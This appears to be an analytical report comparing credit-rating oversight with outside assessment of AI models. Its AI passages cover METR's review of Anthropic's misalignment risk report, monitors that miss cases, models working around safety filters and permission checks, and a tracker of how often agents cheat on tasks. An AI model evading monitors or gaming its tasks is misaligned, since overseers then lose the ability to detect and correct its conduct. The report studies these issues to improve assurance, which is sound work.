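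Buyers seem to have known about the extra risk. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable publicly rated ones, equivalent to a difference of about three rating notches. Part of that extra interest compensates investors for the difficulty of selling the bonds, which a credit rating is not meant to measure. Drexler and Polacek estimate that selling insurers' entire holding of a bond costs about half a percentage point more in yield if its rating is private. When they compared bonds with similar yields, private ratings no longer predicted more defaults. Insurers were therefore paid for the risk while holding capital as if it were lower, much as Partnoy's theory of regulatory licences would predict.

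Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. The privately rated bonds had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than the publicly rated ones. Collateral could justify better ratings for some of them, but the researchers adjusted for the bonds' terms. The privately rated bonds also paid almost a percentage point more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, which would be surprising if they were safer.

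These studies all use insurers' regulatory filings, so their evidence is not fully independent. But they measure write-downs, defaults and differences within companies, and all suggest that private ratings are inflated. The size of the inflation is less certain, though one to three notches seems a reasonable range.

### KBRA's objections

KBRA, which sells private ratings, has published the most detailed reply to the Columbia paper. In it, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) raise seven objections. One is that an impairment is an accounting decision and need not coincide with a default. This is true, and insurers have some discretion over when to write a bond down. But Drexler and Polacek found a gap in defaults as well, so accounting is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

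Several objections concern the estimate that insurers would need $4 billion to $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings were as strict as public ones. The Columbia paper counts a one-dollar impairment the same as one of several million dollars. It also infers a gap in ratings from the gap in impairments, then lowers every private rating by two notches. Cox and colleagues say the evidence is strongest for speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about 10% of the privately rated total. But Drexler and Polacek find inflated ratings among the higher-rated bonds and none among the riskier ones. So KBRA is right to doubt that every rating should be lowered by the same amount, but it can't assume that the other 90% of ratings are accurate.

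KBRA also objects that the data do not identify which agency rated each bond, so the paper can't show that KBRA's own ratings are inflated, and a strict agency could suffer for a lenient competitor's mistakes. But the NAIC's conversion treats every agency's BBB the same, so regulators would have a problem even if only some agencies were lenient. Default records for each agency's private ratings would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about averages.

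The Columbia paper uses employment data to suggest that the agencies most active in private ratings have less experienced analysts. KBRA seems right to reply that the paper never connects experience with accuracy, and that the large agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before the financial crisis. KBRA also has a point that the paper's explanation, a lack of market discipline, depends on a small number of bonds with both kinds of rating.

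Finally, KBRA argues that the sum is small. Four billion dollars is about 0.5% of the life insurance industry's capital, which suggests that inflated private ratings will not bankrupt the industry soon. But private ratings are concentrated in certain insurers. An insurer with five times the average share would need extra capital worth about 2.5% of what it has, other things being equal, and more if it started with less capital than average. The estimate also measures a change in required capital, not how much insurers could lose in a recession.

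### How regulators can overrule a rating

In November 2024, the NAIC adopted a procedure for challenging ratings. It planned to start using the procedure in January 2026, but its computer systems were not ready. According to the minutes from August 2026, the basic functions were operational. Sonnichsen and colleagues set out the steps, which apply to one security at a time.

Suppose an insurer holds a bond with a private rating of BBB-minus. A regulator or a member of the Securities Valuation Office can flag the rating if it appears to be an unreasonable assessment of risk. They might compare the bond's yield with the yields of bonds that other agencies rate BBB-minus. Given Drexler and Polacek's results, a higher yield is a useful warning sign, though it could also mean that the bond is hard to sell.

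A committee of the office's experts then decides whether to continue. If so, the office marks the bond as under review and asks every insurer that owns it for information. Insurers have 45 days to respond and can get a 45-day extension. If nobody supplies anything within 90 days, the office may move to stop the rating from counting. Otherwise its analysts do a full assessment and discuss a written summary with the insurer, which can bring in the issuer or the rating agency.

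The committee next assigns its own grade, and the challenge can go ahead only if the two grades differ by at least three notches. For this bond, BB-minus is exactly three notches from the agency's grade, so the agency's rating stands if the committee chooses BB instead.

NAIC staff can recommend removing the rating, but a group of state regulators decides in a private vote. The insurer and the agency can present their own analysis before the vote. If the group removes the rating, the insurer may use another recognised agency's rating if the bond has one, and otherwise gets the staff's grade. The NAIC publishes an anonymous summary within 45 days. Sonnichsen and colleagues say that insurers can appeal, but the only recourse they describe after the vote is to request reinstatement in a later year.

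A wide threshold keeps the NAIC from overruling honest disagreements, since two careful analysts can easily differ by a notch. But a three-notch threshold leaves room for a lot of inflation. The average gap in the withdrawn NAIC study was 2.74 notches, which is below the threshold. Rating a bond BB-plus when it deserves BB-minus nearly halves the required capital, yet regulators could not remove the rating through this procedure because the gap is only two notches. Moody's similarly criticized the three-notch threshold in the NAIC's separate plan for checking agencies, arguing that a narrower one would discourage rating shopping. Moody's would probably gain business from stricter treatment of private ratings, but these figures support its criticism.

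There is no public sign that regulators have overruled a rating. No such case appears in the August minutes. In September the NAIC cited its power to challenge private ratings in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked whether state supervision was adequate. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports no example of the NAIC using that power. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use it very rarely, for "only the most egregious circumstances".

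Warren's questions followed news of a federal investigation into insurers that had failed to label more than $20 billion of loans as involving affiliated companies. The rating procedure might not catch such an error, because a loan can be fairly rated and still be mislabelled.

### Checking the agencies themselves

Sonnichsen and colleagues describe these changes as a move from "blind reliance" on ratings to "informed reliance". The challenge procedure lets regulators override a grade. The NAIC hired the consultancy PwC to help design checks that would show more about how the agencies reach their grades, and published a draft in May 2026.

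Under the draft, the NAIC would first test whether bonds with the same designation perform similarly regardless of which agency rated them. It would compare defaults and losses, changes in ratings over time, and grades for bonds that several agencies had rated. If the results looked worrying, its staff would question the agency about its methods and make their own ratings of a sample of bonds. Existing agencies would keep their status provisionally for 36 months while the NAIC assessed them. In the most serious cases, NAIC committees could stop accepting an agency's ratings for one type of investment or for all types.

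The agencies supported the aim but disagreed about the tests. S&P warned that penalising unusual ratings would push agencies towards the same assumptions, and so towards the same mistakes. Fitch proposed comparing each agency's past ratings with actual defaults, as European and British bank supervisors do. KBRA worried that this comparison would count against newer agencies and products with short records. The Pinpoint Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argued that federal law forbids states to regulate how agencies rate bonds. Jake Garn, the Utah regulator who chairs the working group, replied that the NAIC would not tell agencies what methods to use and was only trying to become a better-informed user of their ratings.

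Fitch's proposal is the best way to judge ordinary corporate bonds, which have decades of defaults to study. It would help much less with new, customised investments that only one agency has rated. For those, the NAIC had hoped to use the SEC's findings from its inspections of the agencies, but Moody's wanted it to consider only cases that the SEC had formally concluded. Carrie Mears, an Iowa regulator, pointed out at the August meeting that reaching a formal conclusion could take years and asked what regulators should rely on in the meantime. The minutes record no answer, and the group sent the draft back for revision.

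## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, and who pays outside assessors

US insurance regulators who doubt a bond's rating can now have their own analysts regrade it. The payroll company has no such analysts, but a few organisations have begun to examine AI developers' safety claims from the inside. One of the most prominent is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's case that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence fell well short of showing that the models were safe.

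### What Anthropic claimed and how METR judged it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the models that Anthropic had by 15 July. One chapter covers the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low". The rating in its previous report was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

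The chapter rests on eight claims. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to conceal strong abilities, and expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It thinks unnoticed, severe misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, it relies partly on safeguards, which it says would probably prevent a catastrophe. If a model does have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work. It also claims that it considered the right dangers, and that there is little risk of someone having deliberately built misalignment into a model.

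In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

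These judgements are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 1,000. If a later model has a 30% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 3%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. METR's agreement is therefore weaker evidence for each more capable model, and Anthropic has released several since July.

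METR had reached a similarly split verdict in May. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

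### What the withheld examples changed

Anthropic leaves some material out of the public version of its risk reports. METR read the internal version, and examples in the withheld material led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Several of Anthropic's claims about safeguards depend on this monitoring, much of which consists of automated systems that review what the models did inside the company, often after the fact.

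Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a description of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the omission made the monitoring look better than it was, and readers of the public version could not correct for this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* does contain some unflattering disclosures, including a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter related to chemical and biological weapons.

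Weak monitoring would understate a figure that might matter a great deal to the payroll company. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that the model worked around safety filters and permission checks in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. If the monitors catch only one case in four, a true rate of 0.04% would look like 0.01%. METR's doubts concern the monitoring described in August, which Anthropic may have improved since. The payroll company still has reason to ask what share of deliberately planted cases the monitors catch. Anthropic tests its monitors, so it should be able to answer.

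A second comparison also found that the public and private versions differed in emphasis. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but most readers would probably have imagined a smaller number.

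METR also had limited information in October. Its reviewers relied solely on the internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could find gaps in Anthropic's argument and compare the internal report with the public version, but they could not tell whether Anthropic had left a relevant incident out of both.

### What a deployer can learn from the review

The review contains almost no direct evidence about whether a coding agent will delete the payroll company's records. Anthropic's chapter is about catastrophes, and in it Anthropic considers use inside Anthropic more dangerous than use by customers. Customers could not buy the most capable model it covers. If an agent emptied a payroll database, it would be a disaster for the company and its customers' staff, but it would not affect the rating.

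METR accepted the "low" rating mainly because it judged that the model lacks the ability to plan and carry out a catastrophe. That reason gives buyers even less assurance about reliability, because such a model can still misread a file path, and a less capable model might do so more often. A buyer who treated "low risk" as a general grade for reliability would make the same kind of mistake as a bank that used the OECD's export-credit classes to judge whether a government will repay a bond.

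The review is more useful as evidence about how Anthropic reports on itself. It suggests that the payroll company should give less weight to Anthropic's claims about its own monitoring, which no customer can check, but it gives no reason to discount results that the company can reproduce in a trial with invented employees. Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting outsiders compare its public and private accounts. A developer that never allowed this would have avoided such criticism, so a buyer that chose the developer with the fewest published faults would reward secrecy.

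### Vetoes, redactions and delays

METR's October review came out five days after Anthropic announced better terms for outside assessors, but METR had started it under the old terms. The old and new terms differ in what assessors can see and who controls what they publish.

| Arrangement | What the assessor sees | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
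| METR's November reports on Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, but can require redactions in set categories |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Material within a scope agreed with each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

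Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, and likened them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their findings, but it decides whether a passage belongs to a category it may redact, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publishing rights.

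The public doesn't necessarily see more when a developer has no veto. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it could have blocked. In METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is real, and an assessor that sees more secrets will have more to leave out. But readers of the November assessment have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, just as METR had to take Anthropic's account on trust in October.

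METR won the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, so readers can see roughly how much support is missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Deployers can use a disagreement like this even without the underlying data, because it shows them which of the developer's judgements to question.

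OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's version of GPT-5.6 Sol within a month of publishing the full system card, so a month's delay could have held back an assessor's findings until ChatGPT users had a different model.

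An agreed scope can also exclude the problem a deployer cares about. An assessor asked to study a model's internal workings may learn nothing about how a finished coding agent handles permissions. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told a conference in October that tests of a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. GitHub supplies much of that software for the payroll company, so even a thorough assessment inside Anthropic would cover only part of the product.

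SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the comparison with bank examiners, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The point about authority seems right. A bank examiner has legal power to demand records and can trigger penalties, whereas METR can only publish, and only for as long as Anthropic gives it access. SE Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, but their ban on vetoes doesn't change Anthropic's control over access.

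### Who pays the assessors

METR is funded mainly by donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. It says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A developer therefore can't punish an unwelcome finding by withholding a fee. Donors may have interests of their own, so anyone relying on METR should also know whether its largest donors own shares in AI companies.

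Other assessors have closer commercial ties. OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers, in cash or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some testers decline it. For those who accept, future fees can still depend on being invited back. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models' internals and now assesses Anthropic's main competitor. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture announced in 2025 that it would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude and help clients adopt it, so it would lose business if those clients lost confidence in the model.

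Needing a developer's access can put much the same pressure on an assessor as needing its fees. An assessor without access to unreleased models can't do the work that attracts its staff and donors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers supplied their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and approved what non-public information METR could disclose. If one of them withdrew, METR would lose a quarter of the participants. The rating agencies became much more vulnerable to pressure once they depended on a handful of investment banks, and AI assessors have depended on a similarly small number of developers from the start.

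A developer could put pressure on a strict assessor without threatening it, by giving it a narrower scope next time or sending the next model to another organisation first. Personal ties might also soften a report. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

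METR's published record is evidence against the idea that it withholds criticism to keep its access. METR called Anthropic's case inadequate in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed, and METR says Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the review's conclusions. But outsiders can't tell whether an assessor has left other criticisms out.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether they investigated well without having to trust their motives. This would also make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly assessor. Cotra thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should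 concentrate on producing new evidence. Six weeks after her essay, METR published the assessment from which Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. Publishing evidence would work better for the payroll company's questions, since competitors would learn far less from a count of files deleted in a test than from details of how Anthropic does its research.

### Four levels of assurance

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose come in four levels:

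- Level 1 is the best that current practice offers. The auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and mainly judges a particular system.
- Level 2 adds more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements, and covers risks across the company.
- Level 3 would take fewer assumptions for granted and verify more claims directly.
- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the developer.

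The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's October review seems to fit at or below Level 1, since it relied on one document that Anthropic wrote, while the November assessment came closer to Level 2. The levels measure how well an auditor checked a claim, so a high-level audit could still conclude that a model is dangerous.

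Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to spare deployers from evaluating the most advanced models on their own. The audits they propose would also cover the payroll company's main worry, because their scope includes unintended behaviour that harms users or their property.

But Brundage and colleagues exclude firms that only deploy someone else's model from their proposed audits, and say that safety will probably also require assessments of how systems act in particular settings. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold.

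A shared audit could also recreate some of the problems with credit ratings. The paper argues that a deployer could, if sued, cite an audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. If courts or insurers gave a passing audit enough weight, firms would want one even if they learned nothing from it, much as banks paid for AAA ratings to reduce their capital requirements. And if most deployers relied on the same auditor, a fault the auditor missed could affect all of them.

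Several contributors would benefit if the proposal succeeded, including employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which later became assessors at OpenAI, and employees of a company that insures AI risks. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and people who have done such assessments know the practical obstacles best. The paper also recommends protections against conflicts of interest among auditors, including public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

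### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Strong evidence that such protections can work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years.

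The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and randomly assigned 233 of the plants to the new system. In that system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians did back-checks, revisiting some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

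Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but the back-checks showed that 59% did. If the reported violations were real, auditors had missed or concealed about seven in every eight violations. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness, since careless errors should fall on both sides. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

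The reform also led the plants to cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions vary between plants). Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The experiment is more direct evidence on payment than the comparison of S&P's ratings with Moody's before 2008, because the back-checks showed whether the auditors' reports were accurate. But the treated plants got the whole package of changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement central payment alone would have produced. Back-checks may have been essential, because paying auditors from a pool removes their reason to please the plant without giving them a reason to take the measurements properly.

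Parts of the package would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms able to measure smoke, while only a few developers train the most capable models and few organisations can assess them. Even with only three assessors, random assignment would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient, but the developer might reasonably object to being assigned one without expertise in biology. Someone would also have to fund the central pool. The SEC has still not set up the board that Congress envisaged for assigning rating agencies at random.

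Back-checks would transfer more easily, at least to tests with a clear result. Suppose an assessor reports 200 test results on a coding agent and has skewed 20 of them in the developer's favour. A second team that repeats 20 tests chosen at random has a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of the skewed ones. The team would need the same version of the model and enough repeated runs to tell a false result from ordinary variation. Back-checks would not work for the judgement that a model is "somewhat unlikely" to be misaligned, because a second assessor could disagree with it but could not show that it was wrong.

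### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having audited companies pay their own auditors. They list downstream firms and insurers among the other possible payers.

Downstream firms want accurate results, since they suffer when an agent fails. If an audit cost $5 million, 2,000 deployers could fund it for $2,500 each, far less than any of them would spend on a serious assessment of its own. But each would rather let the others pay and then read the findings, which is one reason rating agencies stopped charging investors. Sharing the findings only with firms that paid would solve this, but it would exclude small firms and outside critics. A small levy on every sale of access to a model would avoid both problems, although a government would probably have to impose it.

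Deployers might also have mixed motives, as life insurers did when they bought privately rated bonds. A software company that has already built its product on Claude could lose customers if an audit went badly, so it might welcome a reassuring one. A company that insures deployers against damage by AI agents has better incentives, because it pays the claims when an assessor is too lenient. But it is hard to find enough such insurers, because some now exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

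Governments could pay outside assessors instead. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments might support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence. The proposal may be good, but Anthropic is one of the companies being assessed, so lawmakers would have reason to hear from deployers too before letting it design the system.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield go further, proposing that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy oversight from one of them. Governments would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting them. Citing the credit rating agencies' failure as a warning, they want governments to supervise the regulators closely, check whether they achieve the goals, and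 withdraw the licences of those that don't.

That check would work for frequent harms, because the government would soon notice if agents under one regulator deleted customers' data five times as often as agents under another. It would work badly for catastrophes, because a lax regulator could go ten years without one and have the same record as a strict regulator.

### Chosen results and uncommissioned ratings

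An independent assessor's honest work can still leave a false impression if the developer chooses which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, documents this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

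As with rating shopping, picking the best of many scores tends to overstate quality. If the 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent errors with standard deviation *s*, the best score would overstate their quality by about 2*s*. Meta's versions were not equally good, so part of the gain from choosing among them was real. But Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which finished 17 points apart with four other models between them. The organisation behind the site defended private testing and invited all developers to submit more models.

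A developer could likewise commission five safety assessments and quote only the two most favourable in its system card. A deployer can ask how many assessments the developer commissioned for this version and whether it has published all of them. A public register that listed each assessment before it began would be better still, because outsiders could see if the developer had left one unpublished.

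An assessor that does not need to be invited avoids this problem. In early December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes how models perform on its own safety tests. One set of 25 scenarios measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
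| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

No developer could withdraw a poor score from this table. The large differences are also informative. If the scenarios count equally, Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 of them to reach 50.9%, so a few badly chosen scenarios can't explain its result. The smaller differences are less reliable. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2's score. Adding or removing a single scenario could therefore reorder the top three.

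Gray Swan has several commercial interests. It sells security testing and protective software for AI systems, so evidence that models misbehave helps its sales. Anthropic used it for the prompt injection tests in the system card for Fable 5.1. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the committee that oversees safety there, and OpenAI's model came first. None of this is evidence that Gray Swan adjusted a score, but an uncommissioned assessment is not necessarily independent, and the tracker would be more convincing if a team without such ties repeated some of the runs.

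The payroll company can use the tracker to rule out the lowest-ranked models cheaply before it spends money on its own trial. But the tracker is a poor basis for choosing between the top two, because a gap of about three percentage points in Gray Swan's scenarios could easily disappear or reverse on payroll work, where the model runs with GitHub's tools and under the company's own permissions.

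## What EU law and US bank supervisors ask of firms that use others' models

The payroll company can learn from Gray Swan's tracker only what Gray Swan chose to test, but governments can demand more. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to give certain information to firms that build products on their models. Since 2011, US bank supervisors have instead told banks to understand and test the models they rely on, even if the vendor keeps the workings secret. Both approaches have a large gap for AI agents. EU law does not expressly guarantee a downstream firm any test results, and US supervisors left generative and agentic AI out when they rewrote their guidance in April 2026.

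### Who gets information under the AI Act

The Act divides firms that use other companies' models into *providers* of AI systems, which build a system and put it on the market under their own name, and *deployers*, which use such a system in their work. GitHub is a provider, and the payroll company is a deployer. The Act calls a developer like Anthropic the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' systems.

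The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to supply documentation to any provider that intends to build the model into its own system. The documentation must give the provider a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. Deployers have no such right. GitHub is entitled to Anthropic's documentation, but the payroll company isn't as long as it only uses Copilot. If the payroll company built its own assistant on Claude and sold it to employers in the EU, it would become a provider and be entitled to the documentation too.

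The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that providers receive. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the longer list of information in *Annex XI*, which is available on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI.

| Subject | Firms building on the model | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended tasks, usage policy, licence | The same |
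| Design | Architecture and number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | Also the training methods, main design choices and reasons for them |
| Data | Type, source and preparation | Also the amount, how the developer selected it and how it looked for bias |
| Resources | Nothing | Computing power, training time, energy use |
| Evaluations | Nothing | Results, with detailed methods and criteria for the most capable models |
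| Adversarial testing | Nothing | A detailed description for the most capable models |

Downstream firms also get practical details, such as the maximum size of an input, that the authorities' list leaves out.

A developer could satisfy every item on the downstream list without disclosing any test results. The GPT-5.6 system card, which includes figures on overwritten files, goes well beyond that list. A provider could argue that the list is only a minimum, and that nobody can understand a model's limitations well without seeing how it performed in tests. The developer could reply that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets, and the text doesn't settle which argument would win.

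The authorities' wider access does little to reassure deployers directly. Developers must prepare the longer documentation, but they hand it over only if an authority asks, and officials must then keep it confidential. The payroll company therefore can't tell whether anyone in government has read the evaluation results for the model it uses.

Developers of openly released models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A firm that builds on an exempt model can examine the model itself but may know less about its training.

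### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks the entries meant for downstream firms and those meant only for authorities. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) finds that the form encourages developers to record known limitations but otherwise largely follows the two annexes, so most of the gap remains. Signatories also promise to answer downstream firms' requests for further information needed to understand the model, normally within 14 days. A firm like GitHub could use this promise to ask about a specific weakness that the form doesn't mention.

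The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developers were on the list. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not commit to using the documentation form. A developer that sells a model in the EU without signing still has to comply with Article 53, but must show its compliance in another way.

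The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that it requires developers to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, but only those that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely. The risk of an agent emptying one company's payroll database would not meet those criteria. The chapter does require developers to test models working with tools over many steps, which is closer to how the payroll company would use one.

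Signing the Code does not prove that a developer complies with EU law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which only formal European standards do. Under that presumption, authorities assume compliance until they find otherwise. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates the presumption, but the regulation contradicts this. A buyer that accepted any signatory would therefore give the signature more weight than EU law does.

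### High-risk uses

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for selecting job applicants. The payroll company's coding agent is probably not high-risk, since it maintains software and makes no decisions about workers.

Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, a firm takes on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. An employer that set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, would take on those duties.

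Under amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, the chatbot's original provider must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. A deployer of a coding agent would want much the same information and access.

But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not use its system for high-risk purposes. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough to keep a company's general-purpose system outside the high-risk rules if the company's other materials suggested that high-risk uses were feasible. A company that consistently excluded such uses in its instructions, contracts and marketing could still avoid both the rules and the duty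 to help. An employer that ignored the exclusion would have the duties of a provider and no right to the original provider's help.

Firms that build a high-risk product on another company's model have a different protection. They and the developer must sign a written agreement setting out the information, technical access and other help the product needs to comply. The Act has no opt-out from this duty, although a developer can refuse to sell its model for that use. The AI Office can publish standard terms for these agreements, which would help small firms most, but Punzi and colleagues note that it had not done so when they wrote.

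The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments also added fines for breaking these rules, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Both sides must have an agreement, so a small firm that failed to get one from a large developer could itself be at risk of a fine.

### What the maker of a hiring tool cannot show

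Punzi and colleagues assessed how useful these documents would be to the maker of a hiring tool. They worked with software and compliance staff at Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank. Their example tool uses another company's model, without further training, to extract information from CVs, score applicants against a job description and draw up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The researchers broke the Act's main requirements for such a tool into 94 items and 488 questions.

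The maker can answer many of the questions by testing its own product. Suppose it scores 1,000 CVs twice, changing only a man's name to a woman's. With the woman's name, 40 applicants drop off the shortlist and 15 join it. If the name made no difference, each of those 55 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tests. The maker would have good evidence of discrimination without knowing anything about the model's internals.

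It would have much more trouble explaining why the model gives a particular score. The table draws on Punzi and colleagues' examples of the evidence available for closed and open models.

| Duty | Evidence the maker can produce | What a closed model hides |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Scores for invented applicants from different groups | Whether the developer's next update will bring in new bias |
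| Document how the system works | Its own instructions to the model, and its test results | How the model turns a CV into a score |
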